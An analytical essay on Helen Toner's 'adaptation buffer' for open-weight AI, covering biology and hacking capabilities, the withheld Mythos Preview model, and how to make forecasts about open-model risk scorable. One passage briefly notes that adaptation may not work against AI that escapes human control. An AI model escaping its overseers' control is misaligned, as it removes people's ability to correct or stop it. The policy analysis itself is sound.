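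Her argument depends on a difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But once somebody has reached a given level, reaching it again quickly becomes cheaper, and a terrorist needs only a model good enough for his purpose.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying to control AI permanently would become similarly invasive and would still fail.

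Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". It begins when there is a clear forecast that models will soon have a dangerous capability, and ends when that capability is widely available. During this time, governments and companies can train the people who run power grids and water systems, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines faster. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying open release for a limited time. Toner values the existing delay and would support modest efforts to extend it.

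Part of this position is a prediction that capabilities will soon become cheap, and the evidence supports it. She wrote that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI later estimated the lag for consumer hardware at a year or less. Her hope that society can adapt in time is untested, and she doesn't promise that it will. She thinks there might be too little time to adapt if several dangers arrive at once, or if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

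Some openness advocates will like her conclusion more than her reasoning. She criticises those who show that restriction wouldn't work but offer no other way to reduce the danger. For her, a short buffer is a reason to spend more on defence, and she wants "large-scale, multi-faceted efforts".

### Whether the buffers have opened or closed

Toner thought the buffer for biology had already opened by spring 2025, at least for models that help beginners make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Hong and colleagues' trial that summer suggests the capability was further away than that statement implied. But the buffer opens with a forecast, which can be reasonable before the capability exists. Preparing a year or two early wastes some money, but much of what Toner suggests would also help against natural epidemics.

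No public evidence shows that the buffer for biology has ended. Such evidence would have to show that an open model helps beginners make a pathogen, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of Kimi K3 or any newer model. In February 2026, Özcan and colleagues still described a "narrow window" in which societies could prepare while threats were comparatively limited.

The buffer for hacking is further along. It had clearly begun by April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected defenders access so that they could repair their software. Just Security commented that "restricting release only buys time". By August, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at producing working attacks in one of Anthropic's tests. By that measure, the buffer lasted about four months. But GLM-5.3 was much weaker in long operations, so the buffer for those may not have ended.

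Government agencies seem to be preparing for it to close. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for action on AI-driven threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe powerful hacking tools can be kept from malicious users.

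The lag between models is a rough measure of how long defenders have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates it from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute, and from the time it takes to turn a capability into an attack or a repair. At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, Just Security reported, so that group's wait was shorter than the lag. A defender who needs three months to install a repair has one month left of a four-month buffer.

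### How to write a prediction that can be scored

Even a forecast with a deadline can be too vague to grade. Anthropic said it expected many other companies to develop "Mythos-class" models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. GLM-5.3 might qualify because of its score on Anthropic's test, or might not because it struggles with long attacks. The security company XBOW said that GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos, but "would have been if it had been released half a year earlier" (quoted by Aspen Digital). That makes sense only if "Mythos" means a position relative to other models, but defenders need to know whether a model has reached a fixed level of skill.

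A prediction about open models can be scored if it specifies a test, a level, a date, an outcome and a comparison with closed models. Here are two common claims rewritten this way. The numbers are illustrative, and people on either side might choose others.

| | "Open models will soon let amateurs make viruses" | "Broad access helps defenders more than attackers" |
|---|---|---|
| Named test | Virology Capabilities Test | ExploitBench |
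| Level | An open model matches the best team of virologists | An open model scores 76%, the average of leading American models in summer 2026 |
| Date | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |
| Outcome | Within a year, in a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial, 25% of beginners using that model finish the core tasks | In the next year, most users of 100 programs chosen beforehand install repairs before attacks begin, for 80% of serious flaws found with AI |
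| Comparison with closed models | Their success rate is at least 10 points above that of a group using the best closed model with its usual safeguards | The 80% is no lower than in the year before, when only closed models had reached that level |

The comparison matters most for the debate over open weights, and people leave it out most often. Without it, the trial could not measure marginal risk. It is also the expensive part, because it requires more participants. A trial with 77 people per group, like the one in 2025, would very probably detect a rise from 5 to 25 percent, but reliably detecting the difference between 15 and 25 percent would take about 250 people per group.

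The forecaster should also describe the attacker before testing begins. Zhang compares this to the way medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial so that they can't choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. A model that fails to help a beginner might still help a trained biologist with a laboratory, so a forecaster who hadn't specified the attacker could claim to have been right either way.

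Finally, the forecaster should say how to score the prediction if the test never takes place or the law changes. If no open model reaches the level by the deadline, the prediction about the outcome remains untested, but a separate forecast that one would reach it has failed. If nobody pays for the trial, neither side wins. If a new law requires every DNA company to screen its orders, a forecast about attacks should be graded using the estimate its author gave for a world with screening, provided it was recorded before the law passed.
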